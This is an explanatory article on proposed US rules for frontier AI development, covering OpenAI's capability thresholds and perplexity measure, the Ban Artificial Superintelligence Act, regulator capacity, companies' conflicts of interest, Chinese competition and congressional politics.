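OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, in a statement that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day as Amodei's essay. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going beyond each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI wants these standards to apply to all developers so that careful ones don't fall behind.

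It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But companies would need a text that none of them had trained on, and a model can become much better at using tools or writing software without becoming better at predicting words. OpenAI would therefore use other tests as well. OpenAI's statement doesn't include a regulator, a penalty or a figure for the first threshold, so it is further from being a law than Amodei's outline.

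Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than either company. In September 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

The pause may matter more than the permanent ban because it would apply before anyone had to judge whether a system was about to surpass people. The ban on superintelligence depends on that judgment, which is hard to make because AI already surpasses people in some fields but not in others. But the pause would also stop useful work, and it could last for years if Congress failed to agree on the regulations.

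### Whether regulators could do the job

Under each of these proposals, officials would have to make difficult judgements. Amodei himself notes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future. They think approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection also applies to the limit on monthly risk in their own organisation's plan.

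The age of a model and the share of computing power a company uses are much easier to check. An official doesn't have to understand a model to confirm when its training ended. However, a simple rule can slow companies at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project expects that a rule fixing the share of computing power would add time mostly while models were still fairly weak, although time would be more valuable later, when more capable models could help with safety research.

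Simple rules are also harder to abuse. A government that disliked one company could exaggerate the risk from its models, but a limit on computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June makes such abuse a plausible worry. Amodei wants legal protection against political favouritism, and Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce published rules.

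Another concern is that such a regulator would be slow. Sacks, the former Trump adviser, called it a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him warning that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products. Amodei's June essay gives Sacks some support. In it, Amodei holds up the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI, but also complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process.

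If approval took even one year, it would outlast the lead that closed models usually have over open ones. A law could reduce this delay by setting a deadline for each review and giving the agency enough staff to meet it. But if models were approved automatically whenever the agency missed the deadline, an underfunded agency would end up approving dangerous ones.

### Who should write the rules

Companies asking for regulation would also have to follow it, and they may prefer rules that hurt their competitors more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, since the company had already adopted the practices it wanted the government to require of others.

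Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects a relationship more like Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the company's fraud. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's own staff earn for similar work, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

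Amodei's November principles partly address this, because the law would require evaluators and the government would employ or license them. The principles don't solve the pay problem. A levy on frontier companies could fund competitive salaries without letting a company choose or pay its own evaluators. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would make them less eager to please it.

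Other critics look at the companies' motives. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, who believes many of the safety concerns are sincere. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models, so they have a commercial reason to want restrictions. Scientific American describes sceptics who see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy.

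In judging a rule, it is more useful to ask whom it would burden than to ask about a company's motive. As with an agreement among developers, compulsory tests would be hardest on small companies, but a limit on only the most capable models would help them catch up.

The threshold therefore matters. Hot Air published a complaint that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic starts at 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use, and so would cover many smaller developers. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer above that threshold only if it also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That would exclude most start-ups. Anthropic also proposes to review the criteria every year and eventually to base them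 on capability, since dangerous models will probably take less computation to build in future.

Karpf doesn't think the public has to wait for the companies' preferred law. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Liability applies to every company, but it usually comes after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

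### Developers abroad

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and agreements that might include them are still far off. Hot Air notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. That seems right for developers who follow closely behind, but it wouldn't stop one that could make the same advances alone. The group would lower the permitted risk if China adopted similar rules and raise it if China sped up. This amounts to a competitor clause for a whole country. Having the government decide when to use it is better than leaving the decision to each company, but the pressure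 to use it would be much the same.

A country can also regulate what foreign companies sell in its market, as the EU does. This works well for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, but badly for open-weight models, because people can keep using copies they have already downloaded.

### The politics in Washington

The Trump administration is unlikely to support a law that limits speed. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and the White House Accord that he and the companies signed is voluntary. But his administration accepts some controls, as its action against Anthropic in June showed. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, Democrats will take over Congress in January 2027. They could then pass a bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

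Federal law could also weaken existing protections. In 2025 Republicans tried to use Trump's tax bill to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei called the ban "too blunt" (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*), and the Senate removed it. Amodei now wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

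Anthropic's lobbying has not matched that position. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote in a post on 30 November that the company had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams, which reproduces the post, describes the bill as an industry draft from October 2026. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei asks for nearly the opposite on both points in his November essay, and he says passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes to test this by writing the strong federal bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
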